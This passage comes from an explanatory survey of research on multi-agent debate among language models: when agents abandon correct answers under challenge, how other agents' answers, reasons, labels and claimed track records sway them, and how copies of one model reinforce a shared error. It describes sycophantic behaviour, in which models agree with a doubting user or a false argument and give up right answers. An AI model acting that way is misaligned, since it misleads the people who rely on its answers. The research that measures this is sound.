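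Within one model family, Qwen 3.5, size helped models keep their correct answers. On the 78 questions that all three Qwen models had right, the 9-billion-parameter version abandoned its answer 45 percentage points less often than the 2-billion one. The researchers had switched off the reasoning step in these runs, even for the models derived from DeepSeek-R1, so the results don't test whether reasoning helps a small model keep a correct answer.

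This is the closest any of the three studies comes to testing easy questions, although two correct answers are weaker evidence that a question is easy than many would be. It also involves a persistent user rather than a group of agents, and the rates depend on what the user says. In a separate test with a single challenge, twelve alternative wordings lowered the rate by an average of 13 to 29 points in three models.

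A model that adopts a false answer may still be able to produce the right one. Dutta and colleagues repeated the question in 46 cases where Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer. The model was right in 16 cases when its prompt contained the full conversation, and in 42 when it contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The difference was much smaller for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test and could have been due to chance. Debate keeps earlier responses in each new prompt, so an agent like Llama 3.2 3B could have trouble returning to an answer it would give easily without them.

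### Why would a model give way?

Training may have made the models agreeable. Chatbot developers usually train on human ratings, and Saadat and Nemzer cite earlier evidence that raters sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. Du and colleagues suspected the same of their debating agents. But none of the three studies of challenged models compares a model before and after this training, so they can't confirm that the training is the cause.

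Alternatively, a model may treat the challenge as evidence of error, which is often sensible. People question wrong answers more often than right ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is right, and let $c_R$ and $c_W$ be how often right and wrong answers draw a challenge. After a challenge, the odds that the answer is right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{c_R}{c_W}.$$

If wrong answers draw a challenge five times as often as right ones, a challenge lowers the probability that an answer is right from 60% to 23%, which is good reason to rethink it. An answer that was 95% likely to be right is still 79% likely to be right after a challenge, so the model should keep it. In a multi-round debate, the system asks every agent for an updated answer, whether its last one was right or wrong. The challenge rates for right and wrong answers, $c_R$ and $c_W$, are therefore equal, and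 the request is no evidence of error. A model makes a mistake if it reacts to this request as it would to a doubtful user.

Li and colleagues found that models were barely more confident when they were right, so high confidence did little to protect right answers. Their measure of confidence, based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, had a correlation of 0.07 with correctness. Models changed 9.3% of right answers in the least confident third and 6.2% in the most confident third.

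Some results are hard to explain if models weigh evidence carefully. A flat contradiction is a clearer sign of error than mild doubt, yet GPT-5.2 lost more than twice as many right answers after mild doubt. In another test by Dutta and colleagues, three small models received a false correction of a right answer together with a passage that supported the right answer. Only 22 of 115 responses stayed right. All 115 cases came from questions on which the model had given way before, so the rate would be higher on an ordinary sample. But a model that weighed the evidence should have kept the answer the passage supported. Agreeableness could explain this, or a simpler tendency to repeat whatever the prompt asserts.

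Part of the doubt also comes from plausible arguments for false answers, which language models can write easily. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* compares two messages from a peer that back the same wrong answer, one with generic text and the other with plausible but wrong reasons specific to the question. The specific reasons raised the share of responses that adopted the wrong answer from 78% to 87% for GPT-4o, from 12% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 36% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. The percentages are inflated because the researchers picked cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to sway. The specific messages were also longer, which may explain some of the increase.

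However, a model can come to doubt a correct answer without hearing a persuasive argument. Saadat and Nemzer's follow-ups contained none, and about 30% of the failures that Li and colleagues tied to a type of challenge followed simple doubt or plain disagreement. The experiments can therefore separate the effect of an argument from that of a bare challenge, but they can't show whether a bare challenge works because the model was trained to be agreeable or because it takes the challenge as a sign of error. Testing that would require varying the training, or telling the model that every answer gets the same challenge.

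### The same willingness repairs wrong answers

A model that never changed its answer would keep all its mistakes. When GPT-4o reconsidered the disputed MMLU-Pro questions on its own, it changed 452 right answers to wrong ones but corrected 727 mistakes, raising the share of right answers from 36.9% to 42.2%. The accuracy of the majority vote over all 4,900 questions also rose, from 76.2% to 77.4%.

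When GPT-4o reconsidered its answers, it made 23.6% of the right ones wrong and corrected 22.2% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because 63% of its initial answers were wrong. At the same rates, reconsidering would lower accuracy on any set of questions where more than about 48% of the initial answers were right.

Gemini 3 Pro changed its answers much more selectively than GPT-5.2. After mild doubt, it corrected 7 of its 31 wrong answers and abandoned only 2 of its 169 right ones. In the same test, GPT-5.2 corrected about 9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 54% of its right ones. Li and colleagues challenged only right answers, so their results can't show whether the models that kept those answers most often were also slow to correct mistakes.

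Attempts to stop a model from abandoning right answers can also stop it from accepting valid corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested a safeguard on two small models that had changed an answer during a conversation. They asked the question twice more, each time without the conversation, and returned the answer only if both attempts agreed. The number of false answers that persisted fell from 2 in 200 to none. In a separate set of 200 cases where the user's correction was genuine, the number of right answers fell from 163 to none, because removing the conversation also removed the correction.

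## What in the other agents' messages makes a model switch?

A message from another agent contains an answer, the reasons for it, and a label that says who wrote it, and any of these could make a model switch. Batra and colleagues edited such messages piece by piece to find out which parts have an effect. They used 2,400 questions: a third on knowledge and reasoning, a third on moral and political judgements, and a third mostly on whether to comply with risky requests. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, which in some cases is a behaviour, such as refusing. The other 700 have none, so a switch on them shows only that something influenced the model.

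The experiments used three open-weight models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three copies of one model answered in round 0 and then debated for three rounds. Each debate had a matching reflection run.

### The new answer often comes before the explanation

The first experiment tested when an agent switches its answer. For each multiple-choice response in which an agent had switched, the researchers gave the model the same prompt again, deleted some or all of the reasoning it had written, and made it answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of switches in which the model already favoured its eventual answer before writing any reasoning.

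| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

In about half to two thirds of the switches during debate, then, the agent would probably have given the same new answer without writing out its reasoning. The explanation reads as if it led to the switch, but readers of the transcript can't rely on it to learn why the agent switched.

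An agent that favours the new answer immediately may still have used the other agents' reasons. A model processes an argument while reading it, so a clear correction could make the right answer the most likely one straight away. On a small set of factual questions from MMLU, Qwen favoured the new answer immediately in every switch during debate. Part of the gap between debate and reflection is unsurprising, because the prompt in a debate usually contains the new answer, while in reflection the agent has to come up with it.

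Two further tests, on Qwen only, replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. One repeated a neutral sentence until the text was as long as the original reasoning. The gap between debate and reflection stayed at 47 points, so the amount of text between the messages and the answer doesn't explain it.

The other test used reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question, and the gap fell from 43.0 points to 4.6, so text doesn't preserve the gap merely by resembling reasoning. Most of the fall came from the reflection runs, where the share of switches in which Qwen already favoured its eventual answer rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. In debate, that share fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%, so the test doesn't show that unrelated reasoning removes the other agents' influence. Unrelated reasoning may instead make an agent less likely to repeat its old answer.

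### Answers, reasons and labels

Batra and colleagues then took cases from the first exchange in which at least one other agent disagreed. They showed the reader the full messages, only the final answers, only the reasoning, or no messages at all. If $X$ is the reader's old answer and $Y$ the other agent's, their measure of influence is the change in

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each answer. An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of $Y$ against $X$.

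For Qwen, the bare answers raised $m$ by 0.59 on average, multiplying the odds by about 1.8. The reasoning raised $m$ by 1.31, multiplying the odds by about 3.7, and the full messages raised it by 1.95, multiplying the odds by seven. Reasoning made up 69% of the sum of the two separate effects for Qwen and 60% for Gemma. On moral and political questions, its share was between 66% and 70% in all three models.

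These shares may overstate the role of reasoning, because the researchers removed only the line with the final answer. An argument usually states its conclusion too, so the model reading it could often still tell which answer the other agent preferred. The effects of the two parts also don't always add up to the effect of the full message, which was larger than their sum for Llama and smaller for Gemma.

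Whether a response is labelled as the model's own also affects which answer the model chooses. The researchers swapped the labels on a model's own response and another agent's, without changing the wording of either. The models shifted towards whichever response was labelled as their own, by 0.75 in log-odds for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma, which multiplies the odds by between two and four. Moving a response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

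All the agents are copies of one model, so the label doesn't indicate which response is more likely to be right. A model that judged only the arguments would ignore it. But this bias makes an agent less likely to switch, because it favours the answer the agent already gave, whether that answer is right or wrong.

In another experiment, the prompt described a single other agent as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and its track record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. The table gives the change in $m$.

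| Model | Professor instead of member of the public | Strong record instead of poor | Professor with a poor record instead of no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.08 | +0.56 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.01 | +0.88 | −0.99 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.79 | +1.91 | −0.97 |

Track record had a larger effect than status in every model, and an agent described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. This is sensible, because past accuracy is better evidence than a job title. But the models could not check either claim, so a false description of a good record would presumably persuade them too. Ordinary debates among copies include no such descriptions, so these results matter mainly for designs that assign expert roles.

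### Do relevant reasons help more than irrelevant ones?

Other agents' reasoning also makes the prompt longer, and the extra text alone might change an answer. *The Cost of Consensus* tests this with groups of ten copies of one model. Over three rounds, the agents answered and then revised twice. In debate, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the "noise" control, it saw reasoning from unrelated problems instead. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. A vote decided the final answer in all three conditions.

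The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger, less common numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers the five difficult subjects discussed earlier. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, but the other results come from only 100 questions each. The researchers ran every test three times. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
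|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate scored lower than self-correction in every row, but the only large gap is Ministral's on GSM-Hard. In 100 of 300 trials there, Ministral was right with self-correction and wrong with debate, and the reverse happened in 17. Qwen's gap on the same test is only 2.2 points, but it comes from a much larger sample.

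The MMLU-Hard results are weaker. Qwen's six-point deficit disappeared when the researchers made the model's output more random, with debate scoring 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%. For Ministral, the paper reports a p-value of 0.002, which means chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But the gap is 10 answers in 300, and the test named in the paper can't give a p-value below 0.004 for a gap of that size. The two Llama gaps could easily be due to chance.

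Relevant reasoning was better than unrelated reasoning in only one row, by 1.3 points. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, unrelated reasoning was 4.4 points better. The unrelated texts were coherent solutions to other problems, so they may have contained useful methods. Even so, these small models seem to have gained little from what the other agents wrote about the question.

Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as self-correction. A single Qwen agent allowed a longer answer scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens, while the debate scored 60.7% with 17,401.

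### Three explanations for the losses

*The Cost of Consensus* attributes the losses to three pathways. The first is conformity, in which agents adopt the majority's answer. The second, which the paper calls contextual fragility, occurs when the added text disrupts reasoning that was correct. In the third, at least one agent has the right answer, but the vote selects a different answer. The table gives the paper's percentage for each pathway and the percentage of wrong answers that agents corrected.

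| Test and model | Matched the majority | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Right answer outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 73.4 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 5.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 26.5 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 32.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 58.4 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 85.5 | 12.9 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 80.5 | 14.8 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 70.2 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 24.3 |

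The first column is a poor measure of conformity. The paper describes it as the rate at which agents abandon their own reasoning for the majority's answer, but it appears to count every agent that matches the majority, including those that never changed their answer. When agents saw reasoning from unrelated multiple-choice questions, they "adopted" its most common letter 24–25% of the time, as expected by chance with four options. On MMLU-Hard, 87.2% of Qwen's agents already shared their group's most common answer before the exchange, so a rate of 85.5% afterwards is not evidence that they copied anyone.

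Qwen and Llama agents agreed more after debate than after self-correction on both GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of Qwen's agents ended debate with their group's most common answer, against 73.0% after self-correction. For Llama, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Reading the other responses brought these agents closer together, though the figures include agreement on right answers. Most of the effect on GSM-Hard appeared when each Qwen agent saw only two other responses, and accuracy hardly changed as that number rose from two to nine.

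The confidence stated in these messages was almost useless for judging whether an answer was right. In the first answers on GSM-Hard, between 78% and 96% of the confidence scores were 100 out of 100, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was at most 0.17.

The clearest example of fragile reasoning is Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents gave up 70% of their right answers in the last round. They agreed less after debate than after self-correction, so they weren't converging on a popular wrong answer. Showing agents unrelated reasoning also lowered the group's accuracy by 17 points compared with self-correction, so a large part of debate's 27.6-point loss may have come simply from other text in the prompt.

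The other agents made little difference to Qwen on the same test. It lost 6.9% of its right answers in debate, 6.2% in self-correction and 7.1% with unrelated reasoning.

A limit on response length caused most of one apparent loss from debate. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard, responses were limited to 350 tokens, and 82.2% of Ministral's final responses in debate were cut off before giving an answer. Debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points in that run, but by 3.3 points with a higher limit. On GSM-Hard, fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable, so the limit can't explain Ministral's losses there.

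The third pathway also occurs without debate. On MMLU-Hard, the vote discarded an available right answer more often after self-correction than after debate: 21.0% against 13.7% for Qwen, and 41.7% against 24.3% for Llama. The figures were lower after debate partly because fewer groups still contained a right answer. For Llama, 69.3% of groups had at least one right answer after debate, compared with 89.3% after self-correction. Some of those right answers were probably guesses, since at least one of ten agents choosing among four options will often be right by chance.

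Two small follow-ups tested other Qwen models. On 100 GSM-Hard problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with self-correction, but it lost none of its right answers in the last round of debate. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before answering did better with debate on MMLU-Hard, at 90.0% against 87.0%. In the first exchange on MMLU-Hard, 3.3% of its agents went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. It did slightly worse with debate on GSM-Hard. The small models' losses may therefore not carry over to models that reason before answering.

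### Do larger models give way too?

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied *sycophancy* between agents, which they define as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. They tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B on MMLU-Pro and CommonSenseQA. Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, is the share of questions that did not end with every agent right, counting only questions on which the agents disagreed and at least one was right.

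For two copies of Qwen, the rate was 62.7% on MMLU-Pro and 81.7% on CommonSenseQA. For two copies of Llama, it was 62.1% and 86.4%. These high rates don't by themselves show that agents often gave in, because the measure also counts pairs that never agreed. An agent that keeps a wrong answer raises the rate as much as one that abandons a right answer.

With three copies of a model, the rate fell to between 31.7% and 49.4%. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger groups are more resilient to sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that two of the three agents may already be right, whereas two agents who disagree are evenly split. These models answered most questions correctly, so groups of three should often start with a correct majority.

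The effect on accuracy was mixed. Three copies of Qwen scored 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5% for a single agent, although voting may account for the gain. On CommonSenseQA, the two-copy groups scored one to two points below a single agent.

The researchers also wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even when this lowers accuracy. Groups without a judge did worst when every agent was highly agreeable, and best with a mix of troublemakers and peacemakers. This is more direct evidence that agreeableness can harm a debate, because the researchers controlled how agreeable the agents were. The experiment doesn't measure how agreeable the models are without such instructions.

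For newer commercial models, the closest evidence comes from opinion questions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 survey questions, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. An agent's final choice matched its first in 92–97% of comparisons. In two-agent debates, agents changed their choice in 4–5% of turns.

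However, these agents had little to disagree about. Without any instruction about tone, copies of GPT-5.6 Terra reported strong agreement with 87% of the messages they read. When the other agent did disagree, GPT-5.6 sometimes changed its position on these questions but usually kept it. By a rough calculation from the breakdown of the two-agent debates, copies of Terra changed their conclusion in 17 of the 77 turns (22%) that came right after a disagreement. The rate was about 18% among different versions of GPT-5.6 and 11% in pairs from different developers.

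In another test with the mixed pairs, Qian privately told one agent to oppose whatever message it was answering. Agents that received this forced opposition changed their choice in 7.7% of cases, against 6.4% in the ordinary debates, so disagreement alone had little effect on their choices. It had a much larger effect on their replies, where strong agreement fell from 50.0% to 6.3%.

Some agents conceded a point without changing their answer. After another agent disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B lowered its rating of its own earlier statement from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling's rating usually stayed the same.

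Opinion questions alone don't explain this firmness. When Batra and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B moral dilemmas and policy questions, debate raised the share of unanimous groups more than reflection did, by 37 points on the dilemmas and 34 on the policy questions. The two studies' models and procedures differ too much to tell why the results differ. Qian's results also don't show whether GPT-5.6 would keep a right answer to a factual question, where another agent could offer what looks like proof.

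### Conformity or reasonable updating?

Adopting an answer because others hold it can be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of three agents is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. One agent has answered $X$ and the other two $Y$. The odds that $X$ is right are

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3^2}{0.3 \times 0.7^2} = \frac{3}{7},$$

or a probability of 30%. The first agent should switch even if it never reads the others' reasons. If only one other agent had disagreed, both answers would be equally likely and the bare answer would give no reason to switch. And if the copies tend to make the same mistake on this question, following the majority means giving up a right answer. The agent can't tell which situation it is in from the answers alone.

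A model that is influenced by a bare answer therefore isn't necessarily behaving unreasonably. Evenly split groups are more informative, because no answer has a majority. In the competition mathematics experiment described earlier, these groups usually ended on the right answer. Agents seem to have switched because of the better arguments, although some may have found the mistake by themselves. But when Yao and colleagues ran two-agent debates on CommonSenseQA, fewer than one in five disagreements in which one agent was right ended with both right. Claims about everyday life are probably harder to check than mathematical ones.

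A model can also be wrong to follow an argument. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, plausible but false reasons persuaded models more often than generic text did, so the additional switches were responses to a bad argument and not just to another agent's disagreement. To separate this error from reasonable updating, an experiment has to keep the other agent's answer fixed and vary only whether the argument for it is sound. Batra and colleagues included strong and weak arguments in their test of track records, but the results they report compare descriptions of the other agent, not the arguments. They also caution that a change of position does not by itself establish harmful conformity.

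## Why does debate fail to correct an error that all the models share?

An agent usually corrects a wrong answer in debate because another agent has the right one and gives a reason for it. When all the agents start with the same wrong answer, none argues for the right one. Each agent reads responses that agree with its own and is likely to take them as confirmation.

An agent can still notice the mistake by itself while writing its next response. This happened in the arithmetic example from Du and colleagues, but the agents there had given conflicting first answers, which showed that something was wrong. Agents that share an error give the same answer, so they don't get this warning.

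*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) draws on a similar problem in human groups, described in a 1974 result by the statistician Morris DeGroot. In DeGroot's model, people repeatedly average their estimates with one another's and end up at a weighted average of their initial estimates. If they all start with the same wrong estimate, they keep it. Unlike the people in DeGroot's model, language models can produce an answer that none of them started with, so explaining their shared errors requires a model of how an agent weighs what it reads.

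### How an agent weighs other responses

The theoretical model in *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) assumes that every question has a *latent concept* behind it, an idea or fact that the text doesn't state. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, and the latent concept is the scene in which soldiers hear a letter by Lincoln. A language model has to infer the concept from the question and then write an answer that fits it.

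The idea comes from research on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In a debate, the other agents' responses act like those examples. If many of the responses fit the same concept, the model is more likely to draw on that concept in its next response.

Let $q$ be the question, $\theta$ a latent concept, $g_j^t$ the response of agent $j$ in round $t$, and $P_i$ the probabilities that agent $i$ assigns. Estornell and Liu's central formula is

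$$P_i(g_i^{t+1} \mid q, g_1^t, \dots, g_n^t) \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} P_i(g_i^{t+1} \mid \theta)\, P_i(q \mid \theta)\, P_i(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P_i(g_j^t \mid \theta).$$

The three factors before the product describe how the agent would answer alone. They measure how well a new response fits the concept, how well the concept explains the question, and how plausible the concept was to begin with. The product adds one factor for each response the agent reads, including its own previous response. Each of these added factors is large if the agent would expect that response under the concept. The sign $\propto$ means the probabilities must still be scaled to add up to one.

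All these probabilities come from the agent reading the other agents' arguments. If that agent has a mistaken belief, it also uses the belief to judge those arguments, so it may rate a wrong argument as plausible and a right one as implausible.

The formula depends on two assumptions about independence. Estornell and Liu state one of them, which is that once the concept is fixed, the agent's new response no longer depends on the question or the other responses. This is hard to accept literally, because one of their examples of a concept is the mechanism of multiplication, and the answer to a multiplication question also depends on the numbers. The assumption holds only if the concept includes every detail the answer needs.

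The other assumption matters more for shared errors. Multiplying the factors treats the responses as independent evidence, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another agent more likely to make the same one. Copies of one model clearly violate this, because the same training can lead them all to the same wrong answer. But the formula describes how an agent interprets the responses, so it could still be accurate if agents ignore this dependence.

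*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) uses the same framework and treats latent concepts as an abstraction that researchers generally can't list or identify individually. Because researchers can't check the concepts directly, they have to test the theory by its predictions about answers. *Debate or Vote* starts from a different model of how beliefs change and makes different predictions about the average effect of an exchange.

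### One calculation for both failures

The formula becomes simple if there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Suppose each response is $L$ times as likely under the answer it supports as under the other. After an agent reads $w$ wrong responses and $r$ right ones,

$$\text{odds of the wrong answer} = \text{odds before reading} \times L^{\,w-r}.$$

If three copies of a model each lean 60:40 towards a wrong answer, all three will give that answer in round 0 about one time in five. Each copy then reads three wrong responses, counting its own. With $L = 2$, each response doubles the odds of the wrong answer, so they rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times 2^3 = 12$, a probability of 92%.

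The exchange makes a correction less likely. If the three copies answered again from scratch, at least one of them would give the right answer 78% of the time, and a majority would do so 35% of the time. After they read one another's responses, these figures fall to 21% and 2%. If the prompt for the next round also kept the earlier messages, it would contain six wrong responses, and the odds against each agent answering correctly would reach 96 to 1.

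The reader makes a mistake if it counts copies of one belief as separate evidence. The three copies agree because they share a bias, which the reader also has. If their responses only reflect that bias and contain no new argument, they provide no evidence about the truth, and the reader's confidence should stay at 60%. If the three responses together provide as much evidence as one independent response, its confidence should rise to 75%. It reaches 92% only if the reader treats the three responses as independent.

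Assuming that copies err independently makes a unanimous answer seem more reliable than it is, and this overestimate grows with the number of copies. Suppose all copies give the same wrong answer on 20% of two-option questions, while on the rest each copy is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A single copy is then right 72% of the time. From this figure alone, a reader who assumed independence would calculate that a unanimous answer has a 94% chance of being right with three copies and a 99% chance with five. The actual chances are 74% and 70%.

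Under the same formula, an agent can also give up a right answer. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of the right answer and reads two responses that support the wrong one, each with $L = 4$. The odds of the right answer fall from 9 to $9/4^2 = 0.56$, a probability of 36%, so the agent will probably switch.

As with following a majority, the switch is reasonable if the other agents' errors are independent. An $L$ of 4 is then correct for agents that are each right 80% of the time. An agent that starts out 99% sure would still be 86% sure after reading the same two responses. It would switch only if each response had an $L$ of about 10 or more.

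Under this model, a single agent with the right answer can also persuade another agent if its argument is strong enough, but no agent offers such an argument when all of them share the error. Suppose the agent that leans 60:40 towards the wrong answer reads two wrong responses with $L = 2$ each and one right response with $L = 20$. The odds of the wrong answer fall to $1.5 \times 2^2 / 20 = 0.3$, so the right answer has a probability of 77%.

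### What the theorems prove

Estornell and Liu use the formula to prove that, in a debate among identical agents, the chance that another round changes the concept the agents find most likely approaches zero as the number of agents grows. The agents' responses are all draws from the same distribution, so every agent that reads enough of them infers the same concept.

The published proof shows only that the agents agree within a round. Proving that they keep the same concept in the next round takes another step, but not a hard one. Agents that have settled on a concept write responses that fit it, and many such responses together indicate the same concept, as long as different concepts lead to noticeably different responses.

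The theorem describes a group that stops changing its answer, which is useful if the majority was right and harmful if it was wrong. It also concerns an unlimited number of agents and doesn't specify how many are enough, whereas most debates have between three and seven.

According to a related theorem, if a model reads $m$ responses that all point to the same concept, its next response comes to depend on that concept alone as $m$ grows. The other responses and the question itself lose their influence. Each repetition multiplies the weight of a rival concept by a number below one. If that number is one half, ten repetitions reduce the rival's weight to about a thousandth of its original value.

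The proof uses exact duplicates of one message, where the assumption of independence is least plausible. A person who reads the same letter twice learns nothing from the second copy. The theorem therefore describes a reader that can't discount repetition, and it takes experiments to find out whether language models read this way.

The result about shared errors needs a definition of a misconception. Let $\theta^*$ be the true concept. A model has a misconception about it if there is a wrong concept $\theta'$ such that

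$$\Pr_{q \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[P_i(q \mid \theta') > P_i(q \mid \theta^*)\big] > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $D(\theta^*)$ is the range of questions that the true concept gives rise to. In words, the wrong concept seems to the model to explain more than half of those questions better than the true one does.

In an example from the paper, several models correctly connected the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" with West Virginia but confused that state with Virginia, and all gave the same wrong answer. They made this mistake even though they had a passage to read along with the question.

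The definition leaves out the probability a model gives each concept before it receives the question. A model can therefore have a misconception under the definition and still usually answer correctly, for example if it starts out giving the true concept nine times the probability of the wrong one, and the wrong one explains the question only slightly better.

According to the theorem on misconceptions, the agents' expected accuracy in the last round falls as more of them share the misconception. The proof treats a misconception as an extra, hidden message that supports the wrong concept and that only the affected agents read. Those agents then write more responses that support the wrong concept, and the whole group reads them. This helps to picture a shared error, but the proof assumes that a misconception works like a message instead of deriving this from the definition.

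The theorem also doesn't show that debate makes a shared error worse, because Estornell and Liu don't compare debate with a plain majority vote. Accuracy would fall in the same way in a vote, because the more agents have the misconception, the more of them are wrong in round 0. The argument that debate makes the error worse comes from the product in the formula, which raises an agent's confidence when others repeat its mistake.

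Estornell and Liu add that using more models is unlikely to solve the problem, since different models learn from much the same data. This claim about training data is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

### What the experiments found

The paper's experiments used GPT-3.5 and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral), all now several generations old.

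To test the effect of repetition, the researchers gave models eleven responses to a question and varied how many supported a target answer. They produced these responses by telling models to argue for a given answer, and asked again if a model refused. The target was "yes" on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and option A on MMLU. It was the correct result minus 30 on arithmetic problems and a false answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

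The more responses supported the target answer, the more likely a model was to give it. This fits the theorem on repeated answers, but any reader who gives other opinions some weight, even a sensible one, would do the same. The target was sometimes right on BoolQ and MMLU but always wrong on the arithmetic problems and TruthfulQA, so a model that moved towards it on either of those last two was making a mistake.

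In another test, debate improved accuracy on BoolQ, MMLU and TruthfulQA less when the agents' responses in round 0 were more similar. Arithmetic was an exception, which the researchers attribute to their similarity measure because it scores almost any two lines of arithmetic as similar.

The theory predicts smaller gains from debate when the agents' responses are similar, but easy questions would produce the same pattern. When all the agents know the answer, they tend to give similar responses, and debate can't improve on them. Separating the two explanations would have required looking only at questions where the similar responses were wrong.

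In the main comparison, six agents debated for ten rounds. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a single agent and of the debate, for groups made up of copies of one model. The margins of error are mostly one to two points, but about three on TruthfulQA and on GPT-3.5's single-agent arithmetic score.

| Six copies of | BoolQ | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80 → 84 | 73 → 74 | 61 → 63 | 53 → 88 |
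| Llama-3 | 76 → 78 | 67 → 70 | 53 → 55 | 25 → 33 |
| Llama-2 | 67 → 68 | 41 → 47 | 47 → 52 | 11 → 13 |
| Mistral | 80 → 82 | 66 → 65 | 48 → 51 | 13 → 19 |

Debate scored higher than a single agent in 15 of the 16 comparisons, including all four on TruthfulQA, where shared misconceptions should be most common. This doesn't contradict the theory. If agents settle on the answer most of them gave in round 0, the average agent becomes about as accurate as a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single agent.

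But the paper has no majority-vote baseline, so we can't tell from the table whether debate did better than voting. Even in arithmetic, much of the 35-point gain may have come from voting, since voting alone produced a large gain for GPT-3.5 on the arithmetic problems of Du and colleagues.

The paper also tested mixed groups, with three copies each of two models. The theory suggests that such groups should be less prone to shared errors. In all twelve comparisons, however, the mixed group scored lower than six copies of whichever of its two models did better in debate. Some gaps were only a point, but in arithmetic GPT-3.5 with Mistral scored 56%, against 88% for six copies of GPT-3.5, probably because Mistral was so weak at it. Diversity may still help, but any benefit was too small to make up for the weaker members.

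Estornell and Liu used the theory to design three changes to the debate procedure, and found that these improved accuracy in most cases. Kim and Torr later ran ordinary debate on newer small models, with four agents, two rounds and a majority vote. Their results for neutrally worded questions were less favourable. The figures are again percentages for a single agent and for debate.

| Model | BoolQ | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
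|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 46.1 → 57.1 | 44.2 → 34.5 | 27.0 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 42.5 | 64.2 → 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 → 62.2 | 63.2 → 49.3 | 48.8 → 33.3 |

The comparison between debates and single agents is imperfect. The debating agents ran at a higher temperature, which may have lowered their accuracy before any exchange. Nearly all the debate scores on TruthfulQA are also multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the debates covered only about a hundred of the 817 questions.

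Kim and Torr also reworded the questions to lean towards one side, for instance by asking what evidence supports the view that the food additive MSG is harmful. This wording pushes every agent in the same direction, so it can deliberately create a shared error. On TruthfulQA, debate lowered Mistral's accuracy from 52.1% to 37.4% when the wording leaned one way, and by less than four points when it was neutral.

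If debate had caused this loss by strengthening a misleading assumption that the models shared, accuracy should have fallen most when the assumption was false. The results don't show that pattern. Mistral lost almost as much accuracy when the assumption in the wording was true, and the other two models lost more with a true assumption than with a false one.

### Can agents learn anything new from one another?

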